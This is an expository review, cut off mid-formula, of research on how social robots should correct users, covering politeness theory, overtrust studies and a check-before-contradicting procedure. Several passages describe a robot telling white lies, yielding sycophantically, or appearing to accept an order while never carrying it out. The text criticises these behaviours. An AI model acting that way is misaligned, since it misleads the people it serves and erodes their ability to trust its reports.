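# Robots that tell users they are wrong: honesty, tact and face-saving in social robot dialogue

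## Why being corrected threatens a person's self-image

A social robot is a physically present robot that interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression. Some help in the home, some work alongside colleagues, and others direct strangers in public places. Any of them may have information showing that its user is mistaken. A correction is an utterance telling the user that something they believe, chose or did is mistaken. Designers can build a robot to correct people plainly, to correct them gently, or to let some mistakes pass. The choice depends partly on how honest a machine should be with people, and partly on how correction affects the person who receives it. Sociologists and linguists were studying the effects of correction long before anyone applied the question to robots.

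Suppose a cook making a cake with a robot reaches for a container they think holds sugar, but the robot knows it holds salt. (The situation comes from Hellou and colleagues, who study how people respond to a robot's correction.) The cook hasn't been foolish, since the two containers look the same. But if the robot speaks, the cook learns that they were about to ruin the cake and that the robot noticed, and many cooks would feel a small sting.

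The cook has a false belief about an object within arm's reach. People can be wrong in other ways. A cook who thinks that salt makes water boil at a lower temperature has made a factual error, which a reference book can settle. One who picks a four-hour recipe for guests arriving in two hours has made a poor choice. One who cuts the onions unevenly has performed poorly, and one who plans to lie to a vegetarian guest about the chicken stock in the soup is about to do something morally wrong.

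Findings about one of these kinds of correction may not hold for the others. The cook can taste the salt, so accepting the correction takes very little trust in the robot, and the mistake reflects almost not at all on the cook's ability. Being told that the onions are chopped unevenly is a direct criticism of that ability. The choice of recipe belongs to the cook, and a robot that objects to it can seem to be taking over the kitchen. The cook may deny that a machine has any standing to comment on the chicken stock, and tasting it would not settle that dispute. An experiment in which people readily take a robot's word about the contents of a box is therefore weak evidence of how they would take its word about their conduct.

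### Goffman's idea of face

Most explanations of why correction stings start from the idea of face, which the sociologist Goffman set out in a 1955 essay reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (Goffman, 1967). In any encounter, a person takes a "line", a pattern of words and behaviour that expresses how they see the situation and themselves. Face is the positive social value that the person effectively claims by taking that line or, more loosely, the self-image that they want others to uphold. The cook takes the line of somebody who knows their own kitchen simply by reaching for a container without checking the label.

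The image a person claims in public depends on other people accepting it, and they can stop doing so. Goffman described face as something on loan from society. When information comes out that does not fit a person's line, that person is "in wrong face", and may feel ashamed, lose their composure or be briefly unable to carry on. Besides deliberate insults and innocent gaffes, Goffman recognised incidental offences, in which someone foresees that an act will hurt but does it for another reason. A helpful correction fits that description well. When a robot corrects someone baking a cake, the purpose is to improve the cake, and the cook's embarrassment is a by-product.

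People work hard to spare one another the embarrassment of being corrected. They leave awkward facts unstated, or answer so vaguely that the other person's face is preserved, as Goffman put it, "even if their welfare is not". A robot that kept quiet about the salt in the batter would be doing the same. People also pretend not to notice things, such as a rumbling stomach, but Goffman added that this tactful blindness generally covers only events that could threaten nothing but face. A cup of salt in the batter has other consequences. Human tact, at least as Goffman described it, therefore justifies a robot in ignoring a mispronounced French dessert more than in ignoring the wrong container.

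If an incident is too serious to overlook, the participants usually repair it in four moves, which Goffman called challenge, offering, acceptance and thanks. The robot points out the salt. The cook laughs and says that they never label anything, presenting the slip as a known and harmless trait. The robot agrees that the containers look alike, and the cook thanks it, all within ten seconds. The repair is incomplete if the robot announces the error and then leaves the cook's joke unanswered. Goffman also noted the courtesy of giving people a moment to catch their own mistake before anyone mentions it. A robot could do the same as long as the cook's hand was still some way from the bowl.

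### Five ways to deal with the salt

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) built Goffman's idea into a general theory of polite speech, based on a close study of three unrelated languages, English, Tamil and Tzeltal (a Mayan language of southern Mexico). They split face into two wants. Positive face is the wish to be approved of and thought competent. Negative face is the wish to act freely and not be imposed on. A face-threatening act is an utterance that by its nature puts either or both at risk. Examples include requests, criticisms and apologies, and the University of Southampton's teaching text *Social interaction and face* also includes contradictions and disagreements.

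Even neutral information carries some threat. In *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2007) points out that telling someone a fact implies that they did not know it. The salt correction implies that the cook did not know what was in their own cupboard, which threatens positive face. It also interrupts the cook while they are reaching, which threatens negative face.

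A speaker who faces such an act has five options under the theory. University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) lays them out as a tree. The speaker decides whether to do the act at all, then whether to do it "on record", so that the intention is clear, or "off record", so that nobody can hold the speaker to a particular meaning. An on-record act may be bald, or it may come with "redress", some wording that gives face back to the hearer. In the kitchen the options come out roughly like this:

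| Option | What the robot says | Effect on the cook's face |
|---|---|---|
| Baldly | "That is salt." | No repair offered |
| With positive politeness | "This is coming along well. Let's take the other container, though: that one is salt." | Expresses approval and treats the two as a team |
| With negative politeness | "Sorry to interrupt, but I think that may be salt." | Apologises for the intrusion and leaves room to disagree |
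| By hint | "Those two containers look very alike." | Lets the cook find the mistake, or ignore the remark |
| Not at all | Nothing | No threat until somebody tastes the cake |

The "I think" and "may" in the third wording are hedges, words or phrases that weaken a claim. The bald version is less rude than its place in the table might suggest. Brown and Levinson say that people commonly give advice and warnings baldly when these are in the hearer's own interest, and one of their examples is "Your wig is askew; let me fix it for you." Telling someone about salt in the sugar container is arguably a similar case.

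### How much a correction weighs

To explain which option a speaker will pick, Brown and Levinson proposed that the seriousness of a face-threatening act is a sum:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

W is the weight of the act. D is the social distance between the speaker (S) and the hearer (H). P is the power that H has over S, in that order, so it is large when an apprentice corrects the boss and small when the boss corrects an apprentice. R is the rank of the imposition, which is how serious a culture considers that kind of act in that situation. As W goes up, the speaker should move down the table, from bald statement towards silence.

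The theory supplies no units, but invented scores from 1 to 5 can illustrate the sum. Suppose the salt correction has an R of 2. For an old friend at the next worktop, D and P are both 1, so W is 4 and "that's salt" is enough. A kitchen hand in their first week who has to tell the head chef the same thing might have D = 4 and P = 5, which raises W to 11, and the apology begins to seem sensible. If the old friend instead says that the finished cake is bad, with R at 5, W is 7, still well below the kitchen hand's 11 even though the message is much harsher. Goffman had already noted the role of power, quoting a senior British civil servant's view that a junior clerk's feelings need not count when the public interest requires the clerk's removal, while a Permanent Secretary's feelings are a principal element in the situation.

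Experiments support the separate parts of this theory fairly well, but give less support to the way the formula adds them up. In Pinker's summary of the literature, the proposed strategies make requests sound more polite, and both power and the size of the imposition matter. But people do not seem to measure threat on a single scale. They match the kind of politeness to the kind of threat, using warmth when they criticise a friend and deference when they ask for a large favour. If that is right, two corrections with the same W could still call for different wording, depending on whether the user's competence or freedom is at stake.

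Hints came out worst. Brown and Levinson's theory ranks them as the most polite way of speaking, but people judged them far less polite than deference. Pinker's explanation is that a hint can make the speaker seem devious and leaves the hearer to work out what the speaker meant. A hint may also fail, as when a cook who is told that the containers look alike agrees and pours anyway, without realizing that the remark was a warning.

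Other critics, including Locher and Watts (2005) in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that the theory describes how people soften face-threatening acts, not politeness, which participants themselves negotiate as they talk. Sifianou and Tzanne (2021), in *Face, Facework and Face-Threatening Acts*, report that researchers now question the tight link between face and politeness. This objection matters little for corrections, because the task is to soften a face-threatening act, whether or not linguists call that politeness.

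### Does any of this apply to a machine?

Goffman, Brown and Levinson were writing about conversation between people. Researchers extended their ideas to machines largely because of a group of findings known as "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask about the author's own book. The reader will probably say it was fine, but may give a different caller a less positive answer. Reeves and Nass found that people show computers the same courtesy, rating a computer's performance more highly when that computer itself asks for the rating.

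Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people are polite to computers by having thirty people do a task on a text-based computer and then assess it. Some gave their assessment on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who used the same computer were more positive, and their answers varied less. Nass and colleagues then got the same result from thirty people using computers with voices. Designers of teaching software took up the idea early. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2005) started from it in *The Politeness Effect*, a study of polite software tutors.

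Later research has not always supported the finding. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch tried a conceptual replication of the work by Nass and colleagues, using robots, and their data did not show a similar effect. Heyselaar (2023) concluded that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory no longer applies to desktop computers. The finding also rested on studies of thirty people each, which is a small sample for such a broad claim.

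A more basic difficulty is that people in these experiments protected the computer's face, whereas a correction threatens the user's. People can be polite to a machine out of habit without caring at all how it evaluates them.

Research on how people talk to robots has the same limit, though it shows something about rank. In *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?* (Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues, 2026), German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either another person or a robot arm. Hidden people controlled the arm, which participants took to be autonomous, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Direct orders made up 63% of the 327 requests and instructions in the robot sessions, compared with 21% of the 72 between people. Participants used the bare infinitive, the form found on German "do not disturb" signs, 47 times with the arm and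 never with each other. Yet all seven politeness markers, such as "please", were also directed at the arm.

Coelho and colleagues take people's orders to the robot arm as a sign that they saw it as a subordinate. That seems plausible, but only 13 people took part, seven of them with the robot. The hundreds of utterances from those seven people are not independent observations, so the statistical tests make the result look firmer than it is. The arm was also able to contribute little to a conversation, which gave participants less reason to ask it anything.

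*Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2022) used a questionnaire to measure the formula's terms for power and distance more directly. German speakers read short descriptions of relationships and set sliders for how close the two parties were and how much authority one had over the other. One description concerned Maria, a ten-year-old who grew up with a household robot called Iota. Forty-four people judged human-robot relationships, and another 44 judged relationships between two humans, with matching roles at work and in public places.

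Participants in Lumer and Buschmeier's study generally put more distance between a person and a robot than between two people, and gave the person more power over a robot than over another human. The differences were statistically significant for three workplace roles: a long-standing colleague (power and distance), a new colleague (power only) and a long-standing assistant (distance only). They were not significant for public roles such as parking inspector, where participants gave people little power over either a robot or a human. Lumer and Buschmeier could not compare household roles directly because these differed between the groups, but participants placed household robots closer to their users than any other robots and still gave the users a good deal of power.

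These judgments raise W when the robot is the speaker and the user is the hearer. On the same invented scale, a human colleague of many years might have D = 2 and P = 2, so with R = 2 for the salt, W is 6. For a robot colleague of many years, D and P might both be 4, which makes W 10. According to the formula, the robot should then be more careful than a person in the same job. For the kitchen robot at home, the extra care would come mostly from P, because D is low. A robot parking inspector would not need this extra care, and could tell a driver that the car is in the wrong place about as directly as a human inspector does.

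This is premature as design advice. Participants were judging fictional relationships from the outside, and the formula assumes that the hearer cares how they look to the speaker. Lumer and Buschmeier interpret the greater distance as a sign that people see their dealings with robots as more about tasks than social ties. If so, distance might have the opposite effect, and a remark might hurt less because it comes from a robot. One way to represent this possibility is to multiply the whole sum by a factor *a*, which is 1 if the robot's opinion counts as much as a person's and 0 if it doesn't count at all. With *a* at 0.5, the robot colleague's score drops from 10 to 5, which is below the human colleague's 6 and reverses the advice.

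Brown and Levinson's formula has no such factor, and it can't be derived from ratings of power or distance. Measuring it requires experiments in which a robot corrects people. The factor probably also depends on who else is in the room. If a guest is present, the cook loses face in front of a person, even if a machine makes the correction.

### Softening, hinting, withholding and lying

People use "tact" to mean at least four different acts, and confusing these acts leads to flawed arguments about whether a robot should be tactful.

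Softening a truth means stating it along with something that makes it easier to hear. "Sorry to interrupt, but that is salt" tells the cook as much as "That is salt" would. Hinting means saying something true from which the cook might or might not work out that it is salt. Hints also protect the speaker. Pinker's main example is a driver who hints at a bribe so that an honest police officer cannot prove the offer. Similarly, after a ruined cake, the maker of a hinting robot could point out that the robot did mention the containers. Withholding a truth means saying nothing about it, which leaves the cook's false belief uncorrected.

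Stating a falsehood goes further than withholding a correction. If the cook holds up the wrong container and asks whether it is the sugar, a robot that says yes confirms the cook's false belief. When the purpose is to spare the cook's feelings, this is a white lie. Brown and Levinson's five options range from saying the unwelcome thing to not saying it, and do not include saying the opposite as a separate option. Goffman mentioned circumlocutions and deceptions in a single phrase, as two ways of saving someone's face. The difference between them is large for a robot that people rely on for facts, because a cook who catches the robot in one false "yes" has a reason to doubt the next one.

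An apology doesn't make a correction less truthful, but a hedge can. If the robot is certain about the salt but says "I think that may be salt", it understates its confidence, and a cook who is fairly sure what was in the cupboard could reasonably pour it anyway. Praise can also mislead if the cake isn't coming along well.

A robot that doesn't correct a user's mistake can also mislead the user by seeming to share it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), a paper on chatbots, describes a man named Peter who believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary says that there is no king, she threatens Peter's face. If she makes up an age, Peter will conclude that she believes in the king too. A robot can create the same kind of false impression with a true answer. If a cook taps the container of salt and asks how much of this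 sugar the recipe calls for, and the robot correctly answers two hundred grams, the cook has good reason to think that the robot also takes the salt for sugar.

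## The case for correcting the user plainly

If a cook picks up the salt by mistake and asks how much to add, a robot that answers "two hundred grams" has said nothing false, but the cake will be just as bad as if it had lied. The simplest safeguard is a rule that the robot points out every mistake it sees and says clearly what it is. Researchers have mostly argued for this in the related case of a robot refusing an order. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that robots need to be able to reject some commands and explain why. A refusal with a reason usually contains a correction, as in "I won't pour that, because it's salt", so much of their argument applies to corrections too, but not all of it, because a robot can also correct someone who has asked nothing of it.

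### Harm and the user's right to decide

The most obvious reason for a robot to correct a user is to prevent damage. Briggs and colleagues imagine a person who orders a robot to walk off a tall cliff. If the person has misunderstood the situation, an objection alerts them. If they want to wreck the robot, the objection may still protect its owner and the rest of the team. Objecting is useful either way, so the robot doesn't have to work out whether the person is mistaken or malicious before it speaks.

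Their longer example is Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium. The deposit lies among caustic vapours, and Speedy circles it, stuck between obeying the order and protecting itself, without explaining the problem. Briggs and colleagues rewrite the scene so that Speedy's objection starts a conversation that fixes the plan. In one version, Speedy reports the vapours, the engineer replies that the crew may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes in. In another, Speedy consults the geological charts before leaving, says it expects to fail, and gets a list of safer places to look.

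Briggs and Scheutz had earlier proposed five conditions for a robot to accept an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have a role that obliges it to, and break no norm by doing it. If a condition fails, the robot should refuse and can give that condition as its reason. For example, if a resident asks a care-home robot to follow them but it has to stay in the common room, it can say so instead of ignoring the request or, worse, leaving the room.

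The rewritten Speedy scene also illustrates that a robot can correct people and still leave the decision to them. The engineer overrules the robot, and can do so responsibly because the robot has explained the consequences. Likewise, a cook may choose a four-hour recipe even with guests due in two hours. The robot's silence would not protect that choice, because a cook who thinks the dish takes two hours has not chosen to feed the guests late. Saying "that takes four hours" supplies the missing fact and leaves the cook free to make the dish anyway.

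Unlike the argument from harm, this argument applies even when little is at stake. It also favours plain wording, because the user may not learn the fact from a hint. But if none of the cook's decisions depend on how evenly they cut the onions, the robot can keep quiet about it without withholding anything they need.

The case for correcting users plainly assumes that people listen. Briggs and Scheutz tested that with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and several towers of coloured soda cans. Participants arrived as the robot was finishing a red tower, and their task was to tell it to knock the towers down. It obeyed for the other colours but protested about the red one. If the participant insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed signs of distress, then gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who still had other towers left responded to the first protest by sending the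 robot to one of those. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task while the robot was still refusing. Results were similar when the protesting robot had not built the tower, when it did not look human, and when it communicated by text.

A hidden operator controlled the robot in these experiments, so they show how people respond to a robot's objections, not that a robot can tell when to object. The robot also showed distress while giving its reasons, so some participants may have felt sorry for it rather than been persuaded.

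### When a question sounds like consent

Silence can also do harm if people take it for approval. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) examines a similar problem with robots that respond to a bad request by clarifying the details. The problem arises because many dialogue systems ask a clarifying question as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking whether the request is acceptable. If someone tells such a robot to punch Sean, and it knows two Seans, it asks which one. It may refuse once the person picks one, but its question has already implied that it would be willing to carry out the request.

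Jackson and Williams recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 58, in two groups of 29. Everyone watched a short video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, told a colleague that an experiment had been running all night on one of the two computers in the room. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot believed it to be, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

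In the next video shown to one group, the person asked Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left or the right one. The control group saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Both groups then repeated the ratings.

Ratings of permissibility rose more in the group that saw the "knock over" exchange, by about one standard deviation on each question. The estimated difference was 1.03 for participants' own moral view (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60) and 1.04 for the view they attributed to the robot (0.45 to 1.61). The Bayes factors were about 310 and 331, meaning the data were that many times more probable if the groups differed than if they did not. Two earlier studies, in which participants read similar dialogues instead of watching them, had results in the same direction.

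These are large effects for a ten-second video, but Pepper's question may not have caused them. The control group never heard anybody propose knocking over a computer. As Jackson and Williams acknowledge, the order from a respectable-looking lab member might itself have made the act seem more acceptable, whatever the robot said next. Adding a third group that saw the robot refuse the same order would have separated the two explanations. In a later experiment on how politely to refuse improper requests, Briggs and colleagues found that the robot's wording did not change how permissible people thought the request was. They suspect this is because neither wording implied that the robot would comply.

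It is also unclear whether participants changed their moral views or only their beliefs about the computers. Someone who sees a colleague casually order a robot to knock over a computer, and hears the robot calmly ask which one, might reasonably conclude that the computers are junk while still thinking it wrong to wreck valuable equipment. Jackson and Williams also raise this possibility, and the two rating questions could not rule it out.

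Pepper did speak, but its question took the order for granted, much as "two hundred grams" takes it for granted that the salt is sugar. The experiment therefore supports the rule that a robot should not help with the details of a request while ignoring what is wrong with it, which is narrower than a rule that it should always speak up. The robot can still ask questions. One reply that Jackson and Williams want to test, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", asks for confirmation and also draws attention to the problem. Briggs and colleagues warn about the most evasive response, in which a robot appears to accept a bad order but never carries it out. This gives the user a false picture of the robot, and they may stop trusting or using it once they find out.

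### The friend who rebukes

In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should sometimes go beyond objecting to an unethical request and blame the person who made it, even if that is impolite. For example, the robot might say, "You shouldn't ask me to destroy lab equipment. It's wrong."

Zhu and colleagues draw on early Confucian ethics, which they read as deriving a person's duties from roles such as parent, minister or friend. In this tradition, a good friend is demanding and has a duty to object when a friend is going wrong. Pleasing the friend instead is a moral failure, because it wastes a chance for them to become better. Zhu and colleagues cite the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius: "a clever tongue and fine appearance are rarely signs of Goodness". They argue that a robot that works with someone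 or keeps them company for years takes on something like a friend's role and its duty.

The rebuke is supposed to make the user feel ashamed, reflect on what they were asking for, and over time learn to catch such wishes without help. Mencius, a later Confucian, counted the "heart of shame" among four innate tendencies that can grow into virtues, and thought that shame could grow into righteousness. The seventeenth-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi thought that a slightly selfish desire recedes if blame follows at once, so Zhu and colleagues would have the robot rebuke the user at the time of the request, before the deed. They would have it do so only when blame is likely to help.

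The hurt a correction causes is usually seen as incidental, as it is in Goffman's account of people who say something helpful but hurtful. For Zhu and colleagues, the rebuke teaches through the hurt, so it depends on the user caring what the robot thinks of them. People who heavily discount a robot's opinion may feel little shame and learn nothing. Zhu and colleagues accept that the user must see the robot as an agent, and they rely on studies suggesting that users often do.

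The premise about friendship is weaker. Zhu and colleagues concede that a son's rebuke may not work on his father because of the difference in power, but they think robots will seldom be in the son's position. Lumer and Buschmeier's findings suggest otherwise, since their participants saw users as having a good deal of power even over household robots. A robot that rebukes its user from that position may seem insolent. Zhu and colleagues present the idea that a robot's rebukes make people more reflective as a hypothesis for experiments, and nobody in this line of work has tested it yet.

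Even if they are right, the argument covers only wrongdoing, not mistakes in general. The cook who reaches for the wrong container has done nothing shameful, so the robot can simply say "That is salt." Briggs and colleagues draw on a theory of blame from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues to propose that a robot consider whether a person knew what they were doing before it decides how much to blame them.

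### When the robot is the one who is wrong

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that the robot has seen a real mistake. But robots misread labels, mishear people and work from faulty records. A false correction only briefly annoys users who notice the error, so the danger is that users will believe it.

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a healthcare robot that looks after a whole family says it is 4 PM and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the time as 5 PM, and participants could not tell who was mistaken. The robot was a Furhat, a tabletop model with an expressive face. In some versions it greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and showed empathy, and in others it gave only the necessary information. When the user questioned the time,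 it either restated the schedule without explanation or gave details from its records.

When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose 4 PM and 53 chose 5 PM. Neither the robot's friendliness nor its explanations had a statistically significant effect on that choice or on how much people said they trusted the robot. The explanations did change whom people blamed. The table lists the four reasons that participants most often considered the most likely, with 88 people in each of the first two columns.

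| Most likely reason for the mismatch | Robot gave no explanation | Robot explained | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own error | 44 | 19 | 55 of 63 |
| A fault in the robot or its data | 18 | 17 | 16 of 35 |
| Somebody else changed the record | 4 | 31 | 12 of 35 |
| A clock change | 11 | 5 | 10 of 16 |

When the robot gave no reason, half of the participants concluded that the user had made a mistake, such as misremembering. This is troubling for any rule of plain correction, because a bare contradiction led people to doubt the user before the robot. When it did explain, the explanation seems to have helped by giving participants a specific clue. It mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, and many participants then suspected a partner or a child.

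Wang and colleagues interpret the preference for 4 PM as overtrust, but many of the participants may simply have been reasonable. Nobody told them the correct time, and a person who thinks they have misremembered is right to go by the schedule. The middle two rows are better evidence of overtrust, because 28 of the 70 people who blamed the robot or somebody's edit would still have taken the medicine when the robot said. Even so, they were watching a fictional user on a screen, so they had no memory of their own to defend and no real medicine to take.

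*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) reports a classroom experiment in which 40 Swedish high-school students worked one at a time with a Furhat robot that ran without a hidden operator. Each student answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, a topic they had covered in class. For each question, the student marked an answer, heard the robot's answer and four arguments for it, and then marked a final answer. The robot was right on six questions and wrong on two of the easier ones.

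Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases. Overall, the published counts imply that correct answers rose from 191 of 320 (60%) before students heard the robot to 240 (75%) afterwards, which matches the robot's own score. But on the two questions the robot got wrong, correct answers fell from 45 of 80 to 11.

These figures support both the strongest argument for plain correction and the strongest argument against it. People who defer to a robot are right only as often as it is. If it is right more often than they are, they gain on average, but its mistakes mislead people who had been right. The students could not reliably tell right arguments from wrong ones at the time, and statistically they were about as likely to give way to either. Those with more experience of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, gave way to the wrong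 arguments more often. This last finding is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a small group and the researchers checked many characteristics.

On four of the questions where the robot was right, González-Oliveras and colleagues also varied how sure it seemed, through its wording, speed, pauses and facial expressions. Students who disagreed with the robot came to agree with it in 94.4% of cases when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it seemed unsure. The gap between certain and unsure was statistically significant, but the counts are small, working out at 17 of 18, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14.

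Voicing doubt therefore makes it somewhat easier for people to resist the robot, although they usually went along with it even when it was hesitant. The experiment could not show whether doubt protects people from false corrections, because the robot always gave its two wrong answers in the neutral manner. González-Oliveras and colleagues nonetheless recommend that educational robots match the certainty they display to the reliability of what they say, which would rule out saying "that is salt" when the robot is only guessing.

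A robot's errors also affect how people treat its later advice. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, using face-to-face conversations with the robot Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, and said the same words to the rest without moving.

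In one task, the participant chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, Pepper criticised the participant's ranking of five paintings, which they could then revise. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the third, Pepper made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, interrupted, and asked people to repeat themselves. Its influence over participants' decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust dropped sharply.

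Accounts differ slightly on what the gestures and nods contributed. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, an article for general readers by members of the same team, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the brain responded to the errors. When the animated Pepper made mistakes, a sensor on the forehead picked up more activity in two regions at the front of the brain that help people notice broken expectations and infer what others intend. Among participants who saw the animated robot, those with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, also trusted it less. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* goes further, describing trust as falling faster with the expressive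 robot.

The drop in trust and influence is better supported than the chain from brain to hormone to behaviour, which comes from exploratory analyses of young men and a single model of robot. Pepper's lapses also combined bad reasoning with bad manners, so it is unclear which of the two reduced trust and influence. The difference matters here because a robot often has to interrupt people to correct them in time. Still, if the loss of influence carries over to the kitchen, a cook who has heard a false alarm about the sugar could ignore a later warning that is correct and ruin a cake.

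### Looking before contradicting

Defenders of plain correction can reasonably reply that the robot should first make sure the user is wrong. Briggs and colleagues already say that a robot unsure whether someone has done wrong may need to temper its response, look for more evidence or ask a question. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) turn that advice into a procedure called GAVA. They start from the opposite situation, in which a user tells an agent that it is mistaken but the user may be wrong. The agent would be sycophantic if it always gave way and stubborn if it never did. When it uses GAVA and rejects the user's claim, it is in effect correcting the user.

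The procedure checks one claim at a time, such as "the saltshaker is in cabinet 2", against what the agent has observed. The agent accepts the claim if its observations support it, rejects the claim if they contradict it, and otherwise treats it as unknown. Not seeing the saltshaker in the cabinet counts against the claim only if the agent has looked inside and seen everything there.

For an unknown claim, the agent estimates what each response would cost on average. Let π be the probability that the user is right:

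Expected loss from accepting = (1 − π) × penalty for accepting a false claim

Expected loss from rejecting = π × penalty for rejecting a true claim

Asking the user has a cost too, made up of the bother of the question and the risk of getting no answer or a wrong one. The agent takes the lowest of these three figures and compares it with the cost of going to look. If looking is sure to settle the matter, its value is simple to work out:

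Value of looking = lowest expected loss without looking − cost of looking

The agent looks only if the value is above zero. It then adds what it saw to its observations and starts again. If looking might not settle the question, the formula also includes the remaining risk.

In the saltshaker example, the agent has no idea who is right, so π is 0.5. With a penalty of 1 for wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the claim, either choice has an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, so looking is better than asking by 0.15. The agent goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, which tells it nothing about the claim. It rejects the claim only after opening the door and getting a complete list of the contents, a glass bottle and a plate.

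By the same calculation, a robot can sometimes skip the check. Suppose it is 90% sure that the cook is wrong about the sugar, so π is 0.1. With the other values unchanged, contradicting the cook has an expected loss of 0.1. Looking also has a loss of 0.1, so the robot should simply speak. Now suppose the robot is just as sure, but the disagreement is about a dose of medicine, and wrongly overruling the user is six times as bad. The expected loss from contradicting the user rises to 0.6, so asking is better, at 0.25. Looking is better still, again by 0.15, so the robot should read the label first.

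Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulator. The agents had no cameras or bodies, and the users were simulated and spoke in templates. The researchers built 972 corrections, half true and half false, from 162 starting situations. GAVA judged all of them correctly, but so did a policy of always looking, because the simulator gives a complete and accurate list of what is in any opened cabinet. A policy of always accepting the correction was right half the time. When the researchers stopped the agent from treating a complete list as evidence that an object was absent, it never rejected a false correction.

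A more informative test gave the agent knowledge of where household objects usually are, based on counts in training data. In 308 scenarios, an agent that relied on this knowledge alone, without looking or asking, made 32 errors. GAVA with the same knowledge made 4, and it also used less effort than a policy of always looking. This is good evidence for checking before contradicting somebody, at least when checking is reliable and takes little effort.

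The evidence that a robot should look rather than ask is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compared GAVA with an agent that had the same knowledge and could question the user but not inspect anything, and the difference in total cost was too uncertain to show which was better. This may be good news for designers, because a question such as "Is that the sugar?" is easier on the cook than a robot reaching past them for the container. But asking works only if the user knows the answer, and a cook who firmly believes the wrong container holds the sugar will say yes.

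Outside a simulator, a robot also needs to choose carefully what it checks. Rereading the schedule would not help the family healthcare robot confirm the 4 PM time, because the schedule itself is in doubt. The robot would have to check something independent, such as the label on the bottle or the pharmacy's record. And checking will not settle a moral dispute, such as the one over the chicken stock.

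## The case for softening corrections as people do

When a robot has read the label and found that the container holds salt, people who favour tact agree with the defenders of plain correction that the cook should learn this. But they doubt that plain wording is the best way to tell the cook, because a correction does little good if the cook resents it and stops listening.

A robot can't correct people who refuse to use it, however accurate it is. Jeong (2021), in *Leveraging Social Interactions in Human-Agent Decision-making*, gives an example from an earlier study in which people worked with a robot that failed to negotiate or express its priorities. They often lost trust in it. One participant thought the robot was making the better decisions but would not want to work with it again, because it seemed to ignore the participant's thoughts.

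The strongest argument for a tactful robot is that a truth can be worded in many ways, so a speaker who wants to inform the hearer and also spare their feelings can look for wording that does both well. On this view, a robot that softens a correction is still honest. Researchers have turned this idea into formulas that a robot could compute, one for choosing words and another for making decisions with a partner.

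### A formula for polite speech

The formula for words comes from Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. They consider a speaker who has to tell someone how good their work is, such as a poem or a cake. Call the true quality *s* and a possible wording *w*. Each wording has a utility, a score for how well it serves the speaker's aims:

U(w) = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pres × U_pres − C(w)

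The three ω values are weights that add up to 1 and represent how much the speaker cares about each aim. The terms are as follows:

- U_inf, informational utility, is ln P(s | w), the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth after hearing the words. It is zero if the listener becomes certain of the truth, and falls further below zero the less likely they are to believe it.
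- U_soc, social utility, is the average quality that the listener infers from the words. "Amazing" scores high and "terrible" scores low.
- U_pres, presentational utility, is ln P(φ | w), where φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker hopes to be seen as having. A φ of 1 means purely informative and a φ of 0 means purely kind.
- C(w) is the cost of the utterance, which grows with the number of words.

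Presentational utility is the value a speaker gets from making a particular impression. The model's listener knows that speakers may be kind, honest or some of each, and uses their words to guess both the quality of the work and the speaker's motives. If someone calls a poem terrible, it probably was, and they weren't trying to be nice, but if they call it amazing, the listener can't tell whether the poem was good or the speaker was kind. A speaker can anticipate these guesses and choose words accordingly. Yoon and colleagues point out that a speaker who wants to *look* informative should therefore be more negative than one who simply is informative. A robot tuned to seem candid could end up harsher than the facts warrant.

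The last step turns utilities into choices:

P(w | s) ∝ exp(α × U(w))

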